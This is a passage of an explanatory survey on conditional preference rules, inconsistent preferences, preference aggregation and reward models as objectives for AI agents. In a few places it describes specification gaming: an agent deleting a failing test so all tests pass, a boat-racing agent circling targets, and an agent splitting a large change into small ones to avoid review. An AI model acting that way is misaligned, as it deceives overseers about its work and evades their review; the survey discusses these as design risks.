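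The method starts from a ranking of items rather than from conditional rules. The assumption that new information overrides old information suits an owner who is correcting her agent, but it is riskier for a team that adds rules one at a time, because a new rule meant to make the agent faster could displace an older one about safety.

Without such a ranking, equally small revisions can produce very different results. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan describe a shopper who ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and decides that she prefers bananas to apples. She has to give up her old preference for apples over bananas and at least two others. She can give up her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, which moves bananas to the top, or her preferences for apples over pears and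 oranges, which moves apples to the bottom and makes pears her favourite.

The algorithm in the paper always moves the bananas up, but only because of how its steps are written. It removes a single unwanted preference in linear time. Finding a smallest repair for several unwanted preferences is NP-hard, because a choice that is harmless when removing the first may mean a larger repair for the second.

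Databases and other stores of facts raise the same problem. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* that several researchers have used priorities between facts to select repairs, but that little attention has gone to how to specify those priorities. They propose writing the priorities as rules too. People then don't have to rank every pair of conflicting facts by hand, but they must still decide what the rules should favour.

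### Asking the person again

If one person wrote all the rules, she may be able to explain what she meant. *Preference Aggregation with Incomplete CP-nets* (Haret, Novaro and Grandi, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is looking for a place to stay in New York. She prefers Queens to Brooklyn and Brooklyn to Manhattan, but later adds that if the place is expensive, she prefers Manhattan to Queens, since she would then be paying for a treat. Her preferences for expensive places now form a cycle.

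Discarding any one of these rules restores consistency, but none of these repairs fits her reasons. For example, without "Brooklyn > Manhattan", the rules would no longer rank cheap places in Brooklyn against cheap places in Manhattan, even though that comparison was fine. She probably meant her original order to apply only to places at a normal price. A program could suggest this, then ask her at most two questions to find where Brooklyn belongs among the expensive places.

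The program could show the owner the cycle in the ask-or-act rules and let her choose which of the four steps to reject. Rejecting one is enough to repair the set. This doesn't scale to a merged set like those in the experiment, where repair meant removing over 150 rules.

A person may also have preferences about her own preferences, including how to resolve conflicts between them. A commenter on *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a forum post by niplav, argues that repairs should draw on these meta-preferences and not only on which repair is simplest. For example, the owner might say that review should take priority whenever her wishes for speed and review conflict. This would exclude the first repair in the ask-or-act table before the program counts anything.

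### Combining the preferences of several people

Several people can vote on each pair of outcomes instead of merging their rules. Rossi, Venable and Walsh proposed five ways of voting in *mCP nets* (2004). The four engineers described earlier, who each reject one of the ask-or-act rules, show how much the results differ:

| Voting method | One outcome beats another if | Result for the four engineers |
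|---|---|---|
| Pareto | everyone prefers it or is indifferent | no outcome beats any other |
| Majority | more than half of those who aren't indifferent prefer it | the four outcomes form a circle |
| Max | the people who prefer it outnumber those who prefer the other, and also those who can't compare the two | the same circle |
| Lexicographic | the most important person who isn't indifferent prefers it | the first engineer's ranking |
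| Rank | it is fewer flips away from people's best outcomes in total | all four outcomes tie |

Only the lexicographic method selects an outcome, and it does so by following one engineer. Rossi and colleagues prove that the Pareto, lexicographic and rank methods always give a proper ordering, while the majority and max methods may not. They also claim that a best outcome exists under all five because two outcomes can never beat each other, but this excludes only circles of two outcomes, and the engineers' majority votes form a circle of four. *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* (Malizia, 2018) reports that deciding whether a majority-best outcome exists is complete for a class that includes NP and is probably larger, whereas the question would be trivial if such an outcome always existed.

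People can also vote on one variable at a time, starting with the parent variables and fixing each result before moving to the next. This works best if the variables depend on each other in the same way for everyone. Two of the engineers have an unconditional preference about scope and the other two about approach, so they couldn't agree on which variable to vote on first.

The people could also adopt the network that disagrees least, in total, with their own. Disagreement between two networks is the number of pairs of outcomes that differ in only one variable and that the networks rank differently. The best network can need exponentially large tables, so no program can always produce it in polynomial time. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) studies a faster method, which picks for each variable the submitted table that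 disagrees least, in total, with the others. When no variable has more than one parent, the resulting network has at most a third more disagreement than the best one.

Low disagreement doesn't guarantee consistency. For the four engineers, this method also returns the inconsistent ask-or-act rules, because it combines the scope table that two of them share with the approach table that the other two share. Choosing one engineer's whole network would avoid the inconsistency, again by letting one person decide.

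In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki look for statements that everyone could accept, even if these are weaker than what anyone originally said. In one example, two people disagree about whom to save in a car accident. The first would save one adult and four children over two adults, three children and three dogs, and the second would do the opposite. A possible middle ground is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children, with no dogs in either group.

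Every statement in a middle ground must follow from what at least one person said, and it must not contradict any single statement that anyone made. The middle ground must also be consistent and as strong as these conditions allow. If everybody's statements are consistent together, the middle ground combines them. If they are not, George and Ozaki prove that there may be no middle ground, or there may be several, in which case people may have to choose between them.

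## Conditional preference rules as an AI agent's objective

Most research on conditional preference rules concerns programs that recommend something to a person, who can reject it. An agent that uses the rules as its objective acts on them many times a day, often unsupervised. For such an agent, the hardness results affect how its designers can maintain the rules and how fast it can decide.

### Every new rule needs a new check

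Two consistent sets of rules can be inconsistent when combined, so a designer can't approve some rules once and then build on them the way a programmer builds on tested code. For example, the first three ask-or-act rules are consistent, but adding the fourth makes the set inconsistent.

Knowing that the old set was consistent helps a little. Any new cycle must use an arrow that the new rule added, so a program can start from those arrows and look for a path back. In the worst case, this is no easier than a full check. In the small planning example that illustrated the hardness proof, the five rules other than the one that begins the rollback are consistent, and adding that rule completes a cycle. The full construction has the same form, so deciding whether adding one rule keeps the set consistent can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

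Teams can avoid this problem by agreeing on an order for the variables. Suppose every team accepts the order scope, deadline, approach, tests, and writes only rules that depend on earlier variables and outweigh later ones. A new rule can then create a cycle only if it conflicts with other rules about the same variable, so the team only has to compare it with those. Teams that wrote their rules separately could merge them after the same comparison.

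Combining several agents raises the same difficulty. Suppose one agent decides the scope of each change and another decides whether to ask. The first prefers small changes if the agents will ask and large ones if they won't. The second prefers to ask about large changes and to act alone on small ones. Each agent has consistent rules, but if they take turns revising a plan, they will repeat the ask-or-act cycle forever. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) say that, ideally, a combination of systems that each respect ethical limits would respect them too. They think it more realistic to hope that the behaviour of the parts will reveal something about the whole, and they consider it risky to combine many systems without even that information.

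### Languages that are easy to certify

The agreed ordering rules out some coherent preferences, such as wanting the agent either to ask about a large change or to make a small one without asking. A designer can accept this limit, or allow circular dependence and run a harder consistency check after every edit. The designer can also compromise by merging only the mutually dependent variables and keeping the ordering for the rest.

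Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, see a similar limit when the rules express ethics. Because CP-nets can't represent every ordering, a CP-net may hold only an approximation of the ethical ordering somebody had in mind. They compare two alternatives:

- *Hard constraints* fit theories that sort actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. An action is permissible if it is one of several solutions to the constraints, and obligatory if it is the only one.
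- *Soft constraints* give each combination of values a score and can represent any partial ordering. But some ethical theories only rank options, and for these the paper thinks CP-nets may be better.

Hard constraints can still contradict each other. If two of them conflict in some situation, no action satisfies both, so every action available to the agent is impermissible.

### One check, many comparisons

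A team can check the rules for consistency overnight, before the agent uses them, but the agent has to compare options while it works. Suppose one comparison takes ten seconds, roughly the model checker's average on its larger networks, and the agent compares every pair among ten options. Those 45 comparisons take seven and a half minutes. An agent that made 1,000 such decisions a day would need 125 hours of computing per day.

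Loreggia and colleagues (2017) worry about a more urgent case, in which an agent has little time to choose between two options that would both have catastrophic effects. They warn that the comparison may take unacceptably long in that case.

An agreeing search tree helps in both cases because it lets the agent compare any two outcomes in at most one step per variable. An exact checker that outputs only "consistent" leaves these comparisons as slow as before. But the tree also adds preferences that nobody stated, and someone should review these before the agent faces an urgent dilemma, when it will have no time to ask.

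### Consistent rules can be the wrong rules

A consistency check shows that an agent can obey all its rules together, but not whether anyone should want it to. If we swap the better and worse values in every rule of a consistent set, every arrow in the preference graph reverses. Reversing the arrows of a graph without cycles creates no cycles, so the new set passes the same check. Reversing the agent's five-rule CP-net in this way would make its favourite outcome a large change with quick tests, made without asking.

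A more likely mistake is to leave something out. Rossi and Mattei list programs that met their stated objectives in ways nobody wanted. A boat-racing agent kept circling to hit the same targets, and a sorting program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. These objectives were incomplete, and preference rules can be too. Suppose an agent prefers "all tests pass" to "some test fails", and it deletes the failing test. If no variable records the number of tests, the rules treat this outcome the same as one in which the agent fixed the bug, because "all else equal" covers only the listed variables.

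### How much the worst cases matter

The worst cases may be rare among the rules that engineers write, but there is little data to check this. In *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) say they experimented on random networks because real-world data was lacking.

However, a team doesn't need to know how rare the hard cases are if it treats an unfinished check as a failed one. It can run the checker overnight and simplify the rules if there is no answer by morning. The team will then sometimes reject a consistent set of rules, but it will never accept an inconsistent one. This works less well for comparisons at run time, because an agent whose comparison runs out of time still has to do something, and stopping to ask is safe only if someone is available and the delay does no harm.

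A designer can always keep the number of variables low, so that the rule set is small and easy to check exhaustively. But the agent then has no reason to protect the features of the world that she left out.

An agent may need only one undominated outcome, which is often far easier to find than a full ranking. But an undominated outcome can be poor. Suppose an agent has two options that differ on 20 independent variables. One is better on every variable except delivery date, and the other is better only on delivery date. Under plain rules, neither dominates the other, so the agent may choose the option that is worse on 19 variables. Importance statements can rule out that option, but they also make it easier to write contradictions.

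### Ethical priorities as a second CP-net

The two recent advances in checking and repair have not yet been connected to an agent's behaviour. Rauer and colleagues published the polynomial-time test at AAAI 2025 with proofs but did not try it on an agent, and their 2026 repair experiment used synthetic rules. Older research does address how an AI should act, using CP-nets for ethical principles.

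In the design that Rossi and Mattei describe, an agent has two CP-nets, one for a person's preferences and one for ethical priorities. It decides as follows:

1. It measures the distance between the two networks.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, it follows the person's preferences.
3. Otherwise, it goes down her ranking until it reaches a decision close enough to the ethical one. A second threshold defines "close enough".

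Slides by Rossi outline a different design, which merges the two networks, gives the moral one priority and uses preferences only where they are consistent with it.

The distance between two networks counts their disagreements over pairs of outcomes. A pair adds 1 if the networks rank it in opposite ways, and 0 if they rank it the same way or both leave it unranked. If only one network ranks the pair, the pair adds a penalty of at least 0.5 and less than 1. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one network ranks gives a distance between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether the distance is zero.

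*On the Distance Between CP-nets* therefore offers approximations. One puts the variables in an order that suits both networks, ranks all outcomes as a dictionary ranks words, and counts the pairs on which the two rankings differ. The program doesn't have to write out the rankings. With m two-valued variables, each table row on which the networks disagree adds

2^(f + m − 1 − k)

pairs, where f is the number of variables that come later in the order and k is the number of parents the variable has in either network. The total number of pairs is 2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1).

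Suppose the ethical network is the agent's five-rule CP-net and the owner's network differs from it in one row:

| The owner's different row | Pairs in dispute | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| large > small | 16 of 28 | 0.57 |
| large : act > ask | 4 of 28 | 0.14 |
| ask : full > quick | 2 of 28 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the owner in the second row would pass. The agent would follow her preferences and make large changes without asking whenever a task required them. The ethical network has a row for this case, but the distance only reflects how many pairs are in dispute, not how much harm a disagreement could do.

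This gets worse with more variables. Suppose there are 20, and the networks disagree only on whether to ask before a large change to a production database. The approach variable then has two parents. The distance is about one in four million if approach comes last in the order, but about 3% if it comes third, directly after its parents. Both orders are legitimate if nothing else depends on these variables. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that the order can change the result, and their other approximation doesn't depend on it. But any measure that averages over situations will give little weight to a rare one, and safety rules often cover rare situations. A designer could avoid this problem by testing each decision against the ethical network, even when the two networks are close overall.

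In experiments, the approximations were fast and fairly accurate. Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from two to nine variables. With nine variables, the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair to compute, and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. One approximation was wrong about which of two CP-nets was closer to a third in about 9% of cases, and the other in about 13%. *CPMetric* (2018) trains a neural network to estimate the distance, with value alignment among the intended uses. An error in that estimate could let the agent follow preferences that the ethical CP-net should have overruled.

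A companion paper, *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, tested the decision procedure and reported that following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as judged by the person's own preferences. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the principles were the right ones. Rossi and Mattei leave open who should choose the principles and how they should change as a society's ethics change.

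### Predicting when people break a rule

Some of the same researchers later asked whether such networks can capture when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) gave people 25 short stories about someone who wants to cut in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. The participants judged whether cutting in line was acceptable and answered questions about its effects, such as how the person at the front of the line would fare.

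According to the 2022 preprint of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, no simple rule explained the answers. People often allowed cutting, so "don't cut" doesn't fit, and "cut only if you don't want what the line is for" doesn't explain the variation either. Answers to the question "what if everyone did this?" were most strongly related to the judgments. The order of the questions made no detectable difference in any of the 25 stories, so thinking about the consequences first didn't seem to change people's minds. That is mild evidence that they already had views on these cases, unlike the people in the framing experiments described earlier.

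The researchers extended CP-nets to *SEP-nets*, which have three kinds of variable. Scenario variables describe the circumstances, such as being at an airport. Evaluation variables hold estimates of the consequences, and preference variables represent the choice itself. Two outcomes are comparable only if they have the same scenario and evaluations. An ordinary CP-net can also use circumstances as parents without ranking their values, but SEP-nets add an explicit step for estimating consequences.

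The better of two SEP-net versions predicted 78.7% of the judgments correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, was equally accurate but took 109 milliseconds to train, compared with 22 for SEP-net. Awad and colleagues say in their abstract that their model outperforms standard methods, which is true of the other three they tried. The result is only indirectly relevant to agents, because the model predicted what people would say about a stranger in a queue and had a single preference variable, so it could not have inconsistencies between variables.

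### Rules about courses of action

An agent's owner often cares about how the agent reaches a result. "The agent asked for approval" is true at the end whether it asked before changing the code or an hour afterwards. If the difference matters, the variable has to describe the whole course of action. For example, an approval variable could have the values "before the change", "afterwards" and "never".

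The rules work as before, except that each outcome now describes a course of action. Longer plans don't make the consistency check harder, because it depends only on the variables and rules. The planning program does the extra work, because it has to store the relevant history. To track whether approval comes before the change, it needs three states: neither has happened, approval came first, or the change came first. Ten such goals give up to 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, which the planner has to track along with the state of the code.

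For complete, acyclic CP-nets, the forward sweep still works if the program checks at each step whether any plan achieves the better value together with the values already chosen. If none does, it takes the other value. With 20 two-valued variables, this requires solving at most 20 planning problems, and the resulting plan is undominated among those the agent can carry out. Each planning problem may be hard, but the agent would have to solve at least one whatever form its objective took.

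Rules about single decisions can also fail over a sequence of actions. Suppose the agent prefers to ask about large changes and to act alone on small ones. It could split a large change into 30 small ones and make each without asking. Every step follows the rules, but the result is a large change that nobody has reviewed. Preventing this requires a variable for the combined scope of related changes, and someone has to decide which changes are related.

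Some combinations of values describe outcomes that no plan can produce. Suppose the company's permissions block large changes without approval. Three of the four ask-or-act outcomes remain, and the rules that compare them directly rank them, from worst to best, as (large, ask), (small, ask), (small, act). But the usual definition of dominance allows a chain to pass through the blocked outcome, (large, act), so all three still dominate each other. A designer could count only chains of possible outcomes, but the agent's preferences would then depend on its permissions, and the contradiction would return if someone relaxed them.

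### Uncertain results and reinforcement learning

The rules rank only outcomes, and a plan rarely guarantees a particular outcome. One cautious way to extend the rules to plans is *stochastic dominance*. A set of outcomes is upward-closed if, for each outcome in the set, every better outcome is also in the set. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every upward-closed set, A is at least as likely as B to end in that set.

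Suppose the rules rank a fast, safe release above a slow, safe one, and both above losing data. Plan A is certain to give the slow, safe release. Plan B gives the fast, safe release with probability 0.9 and loses data with probability 0.1. B is more likely to reach the best outcome, but A is more likely to reach one of the best two, so neither plan is at least as good as the other. This holds even if B's chance of losing data is one in a billion.

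In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so a designer has to turn the preference rules into numbers. She can do this for any consistent set of rules by giving better outcomes higher numbers, but the rules don't determine how far apart the numbers should be. Suppose plan A always gives the middle of three results, while plan B gives the best result 90% of the time and the worst 10% of the time. If she scores the results 2, 1 and 0, plan B has the higher average, 1.8 against 1. If she scores them 100, 99 and 0, plan A has the higher average, 99 against 90. Both scales agree with every rule, so she sets the agent's attitude to risk when she picks the numbers, perhaps without noticing.

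Rossi and Mattei describe a way to learn limits from examples and keep them separate from the reward. A parent marks films that a child may or may not watch, and a recommender system learns these limits and the films' ratings. It learns one policy for the reward and another for the limits, and an adjustable parameter sets the weight of each. Later work extended the method to sequences of decisions, with a program that chooses between the policies at each step. The method doesn't use conditional preference rules, and Rossi and Mattei list combining rules for ethical limits with learned goals as an open problem. They ask how to measure the distance between a set of rules and a learned policy, and what the agent should do when the two are too far apart.

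## Inconsistent preferences under reward functions, reward models and written principles

Most AI systems get their objective in some form other than formal conditional rules. A designer may write a numerical reward function, train a reward model on people's comparisons, or write principles in prose. The ask-or-act conflict can arise under any of the three.

### Utilities and reward functions

A reward function is a utility function for the results that a learning program can reach. To agree with all four ask-or-act rules, a utility function u would have to satisfy

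u(large, act) < u(large, ask) < u(small, ask) < u(small, act) < u(large, act)

No number is smaller than itself, so the designer has to break at least one rule. If she types in four numbers directly, she overrules somebody, perhaps without knowing it, and the finished function doesn't show which rule she broke. If she first collects the rules as inequalities and runs a solver on them, it will report that no solution exists. She can see the conflict this way only because she collected the rules before choosing the numbers.

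*Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) describes when numbers are enough to represent a person's preferences. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain rationality assumptions, one number per outcome encodes all those preferences, even though there are infinitely many lotteries. One assumption is transitivity, so the theorem doesn't apply to anyone who holds all four rules. Another is completeness, so the designer must also decide every pair that the rules left unranked. The resulting numbers measure how large a risk is worth taking, which the rules can't express.

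One number per outcome is too many when 20 two-valued variables give over a million outcomes. A common remedy is to split the variables into small groups that may overlap, give each group its own table of numbers, and add up the entries. This structure is usually called *generalized additive independence*. The agent's five-rule CP-net fits into two tables that share the approach variable:

| Scope and approach | Number | Approach and tests | Number |
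|---|---|---|---|
| large, act | 0 | act, quick | 0 |
| large, ask | 2 | act, full | 1 |
| small, ask | 4 | ask, full | 0 |
| small, act | 6 | ask, quick | 1 |

The sums run from 0 for (large, act, quick) to 7 for (small, act, full) and agree with all five rules. They also rank the one pair that the rules leave unranked, with 4 for (small, ask, full) and 3 for (large, ask, quick). Changing the entry for "small, ask" from 4 to 2.5 would reverse that ranking and still agree with every rule.

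With 20 variables in a chain of 19 overlapping pairs, the tables have 76 entries. Only 40 of these are independent, because a designer can shift amounts between tables that share a variable. Two of the 40 set the zero and the unit of the scale, which leaves 38 numbers to elicit. The standard method is to ask the person to choose between an outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The p at which the person has no preference is the outcome's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. For (small, ask, quick) in the tables above, the utility would be 5/7, or about 0.71.

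Finding p to the nearest percent takes about seven yes-or-no answers, so 38 numbers take about 266. That is roughly twice the 135 comparisons that were enough for a CP-net with one parent per variable, and questions about gambles are harder to answer. Larger groups need more answers, since a group of five variables has 32 entries.

Comparing two outcomes then takes only two sums of 19 entries each. No consistency check is needed because any entries produce a ranking without cycles, so a mistaken entry never shows up as a contradiction.

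### What a reward model does with a cycle

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the chosen ones score higher, and the language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, write it, the probability that somebody prefers answer A to answer B is

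P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a difference of 1.39 means 80%.

Now suppose 100 people compare each pair of three answers. Eighty prefer A to B, 80 prefer B to C, and 80 prefer C to A. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make these choices most probable. Write d₁ = r(A) − r(B), d₂ = r(B) − r(C) and d₃ = r(C) − r(A). The quantity to maximise is

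ℓ(d₁) + ℓ(d₂) + ℓ(d₃), where ℓ(d) = 80 log σ(d) + 20 log σ(−d)

The three differences add up to zero whatever the scores. The curve ℓ bends downward everywhere, so for a fixed total the sum is greatest when the three differences are equal, which makes each of them zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. It would give the same scores if the 300 choices had split that way, so a reader of the scores can't tell a circle of 80% majorities from indifference among the three.

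The same thing happens with the ask-or-act conflict. If the four engineers who each reject one of the rules label all six pairs of outcomes, each outcome beats one neighbour in the circle by three votes to one, loses to the other by the same margin, and ties with the outcome opposite. Every outcome therefore wins 6 of its 12 votes, and the fitted scores are all equal.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If all four outcomes earn the same reward, only this penalty matters, so the agent keeps its original mix of the four behaviours and the engineers' votes don't influence whether it asks.

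When the majorities differ in size, the model does produce a ranking. Suppose 90 of 100 people prefer A to B, 80 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. A wins 130 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 90 and C wins 80. A therefore gets the highest score and C the lowest, and the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer A to C. If people had compared A with C ten times as often and split in the same proportion, C would have had the highest score. The designer's choice of how often to show each pair can therefore determine which option ranks highest.

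*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences don't form a cycle, as they do in Condorcet's paradox.

### How often comparison data contain cycles

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They assume that each labeller draws a complete ranking at random, though some rankings may be more likely than others. With three labellers, three answers and equally likely rankings, a cycle occurs in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Measured rates are more informative, because real labellers presumably agree more than random rankings do, and a single small cycle among thousands of answers may do little harm.

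Most measurements concern language models acting as judges, which developers now often use in place of people. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to questions and looked for circular preferences among three answers. They found them in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude cases where the first two choices already ruled out a circle, so a judge choosing at random would have had a rate of 50%. The dataset holds 1.3 million human judgments, but the paper does not report a matching rate for the people who made them.

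The rate of intransitivity depends on the judge, the material and the method. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports 2% for GPT-4o's labels on another dataset. It also found more intransitivity when judges reasoned step by step before comparing two answers, even though their accuracy went up. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency generally increased as the systems it compared became closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was more inconsistent throughout. Both results suggest that many cycles are errors in comparing answers of similar quality. *ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles as errors and removes cyclic comparisons from the data used to train a judge.

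Evidence from people and from mixed criteria is less direct. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) found circles in most of seven datasets, including an election and online game matches, and in five of them over half of the players belonged to at least one circle. But matches show who beat whom, not what anyone prefers. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which language model is better at each subject of a standard exam. In 51 of 57 subjects, at least one of the 20 possible sets of three measures, chosen from six, produced a circle of models. With so many sets to try, this result shows that circles are easy to find, but not that they are frequent.

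Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise can explain the cycles. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should hit. If a model had one ranking plus independent random noise, then whenever it chose i over j and j over k at least half the time, it would choose i over k at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models violated this rule by more than noise could explain, and the violations remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

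Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and switches between them, which can produce inconsistent preferences just as the four engineers' consistent rankings form a cycle when combined. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and probability of choosing at random. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for data from people.

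The mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking, but it can't be the whole explanation. In eight of the 29 combinations of chooser and task, fitting the mixture produced only one ranking, although the noise test had rejected a single ranking almost everywhere. Tests on artificial data also showed that the method becomes less reliable with five rankings, which is close to the number it gave for DeepSeek-R1. Half-lives have correct answers, so several rankings of them can't reflect several systems of value.

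### Models that keep the cycle

A reward model cannot represent the cycle because it scores each answer with a single number. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues gives each answer a list of numbers instead. In the simplest version, the list describes an arrow of length one from the centre of a circle. If A's arrow points at angle a and B's at angle b, the score for A over B is sin(b − a), which σ turns into a probability as before.

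This version fits the ask-or-act outcomes if their four arrows are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with each arrow a quarter turn behind the arrow of the outcome it beats. Neighbours then score 1 and opposites score 0. Multiplying the scores by 1.1 gives probabilities of 75% for neighbours and 50% for opposites, which match the engineers' votes exactly.

Zhang and colleagues tested a Bradley–Terry model and their own model on four sets of circular preferences constructed from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the choices, while theirs predicted all of them. A Bradley–Terry model puts the options in a single ranking, so it can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, or 67%. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, but not that real data contain enough of them for this to matter.

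Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a limit. Suppose the agent can also post a draft, which everybody prefers to the other four outcomes. The draft's arrow would have to lie less than half a turn behind all four of the others, which is impossible because they are spread around the whole circle. More dimensions solve this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions some other cycle causes the same problem. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the circular part:

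score for A over B = r(A) − r(B) + circular part

A large r for the draft puts it above everything else and leaves the circle intact.

The practical gains so far are small. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well models pick the best of four answers, the combined model scored 57.6% against Bradley–Terry's 55.9% with a small base model, and 71.0% against 70.1% with a larger one. In two tests of the larger model, removing one of the design's components improved the average by 0.4 or 0.6 points, so the 0.9-point gain may be partly luck. In the one trained model the paper reports checking, the circular part also seemed to have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking, so a developer couldn't use its size to measure how much people disagree.

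A model that represents a cycle still doesn't determine what the agent should do. *Nash learning from human feedback* treats the choice as a game between two copies of the language model, in which a copy wins if people would prefer its answer to the other's. One version repeatedly raises the probability of an answer according to how often it beats the model's current answers. The goal is an equilibrium, where neither copy can win more than half the time by changing its behaviour.

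If a majority prefers one answer to every other, the equilibrium is to always give that answer, so the agent would post the draft. Liu and colleagues prove that the agent mixes several answers exactly when no such answer exists. Without the draft, one equilibrium for the engineers' votes is to choose each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. Any other mixture that gives opposite outcomes equal probability is also an equilibrium. For example, the agent could split evenly between asking about large changes and making small ones alone, or between making large changes alone and asking about small ones.

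Liu and colleagues count mixing as an advantage because it preserves minority opinions, whereas ordinary reward-based training, if run to completion, tends to settle on one answer. Mixing makes sense for questions of taste or politics, but it is a poor way for an agent to decide whether to change a company's code without review, since the agent would sometimes make the change just because the engineers had failed to agree.

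### Conflicts in written principles

Some developers describe how their models should behave in a long document, known as a model spec or a constitution, and use it to produce training signals. Much of the document is conditional rules written in prose. A company could write "ask before large changes", "keep requests to reviewers small", "don't interrupt people over small things" and "when working alone, get as much done as possible" on four separate pages, and readers probably wouldn't notice that the rules form a cycle. No formal consistency test applies, because the text doesn't specify the variables or define words like "large".

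Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts by experiment:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", and had language models write user requests that set the two values against each other. They also had versions written in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced over 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.
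2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
3. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The spread of the ratings measured how much the twelve models disagreed.

In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly, and on over 70,000, most of the models did.

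The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own spec, which the paper describes as the only detailed one public at the time. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. If all five OpenAI models failed on the same request, the researchers suspected a problem with the spec. All five failed on 1.1% of random requests and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers grouped requests into narrower bands of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% to 9.7%.

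Some of these cases look like the clash between the rules about large changes and near deadlines, where the conditions of both rules hold at once. Under one principle, the model should assume that users have good intentions, while other principles restrict dangerous information. For some requests with a plausible research purpose, the model violates the restrictions if it answers and the assumption of good intentions if it refuses.

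Other cases are less convincing examples of contradictions. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec told them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The paper treats this as a tension between that principle and factual accuracy, but the refusals could equally mean that training failed to teach the models a clear instruction.

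The judges didn't agree reliably either. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When an answer gave a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution, one judge found no false statement in it, while another counted the omission itself as a failure of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take such disputes as evidence that the wording is ambiguous, but the disputes also make it hard to say how many real contradictions the spec contains.

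The percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter a conflict, because the researchers designed every request to cause one. A stress test, like a search for short cycles in a set of formal rules, can find contradictions in the principles but can't rule them out. It also covers only the models and the version of the document that the researchers used, so it needs to be repeated after any later edit.

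### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

All these methods try to represent preferences faithfully. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong aim. They criticise a cluster of four assumptions:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility.
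- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

They counter that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some values have no common measure, and that preferences change with time and context. Utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They conclude that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards.

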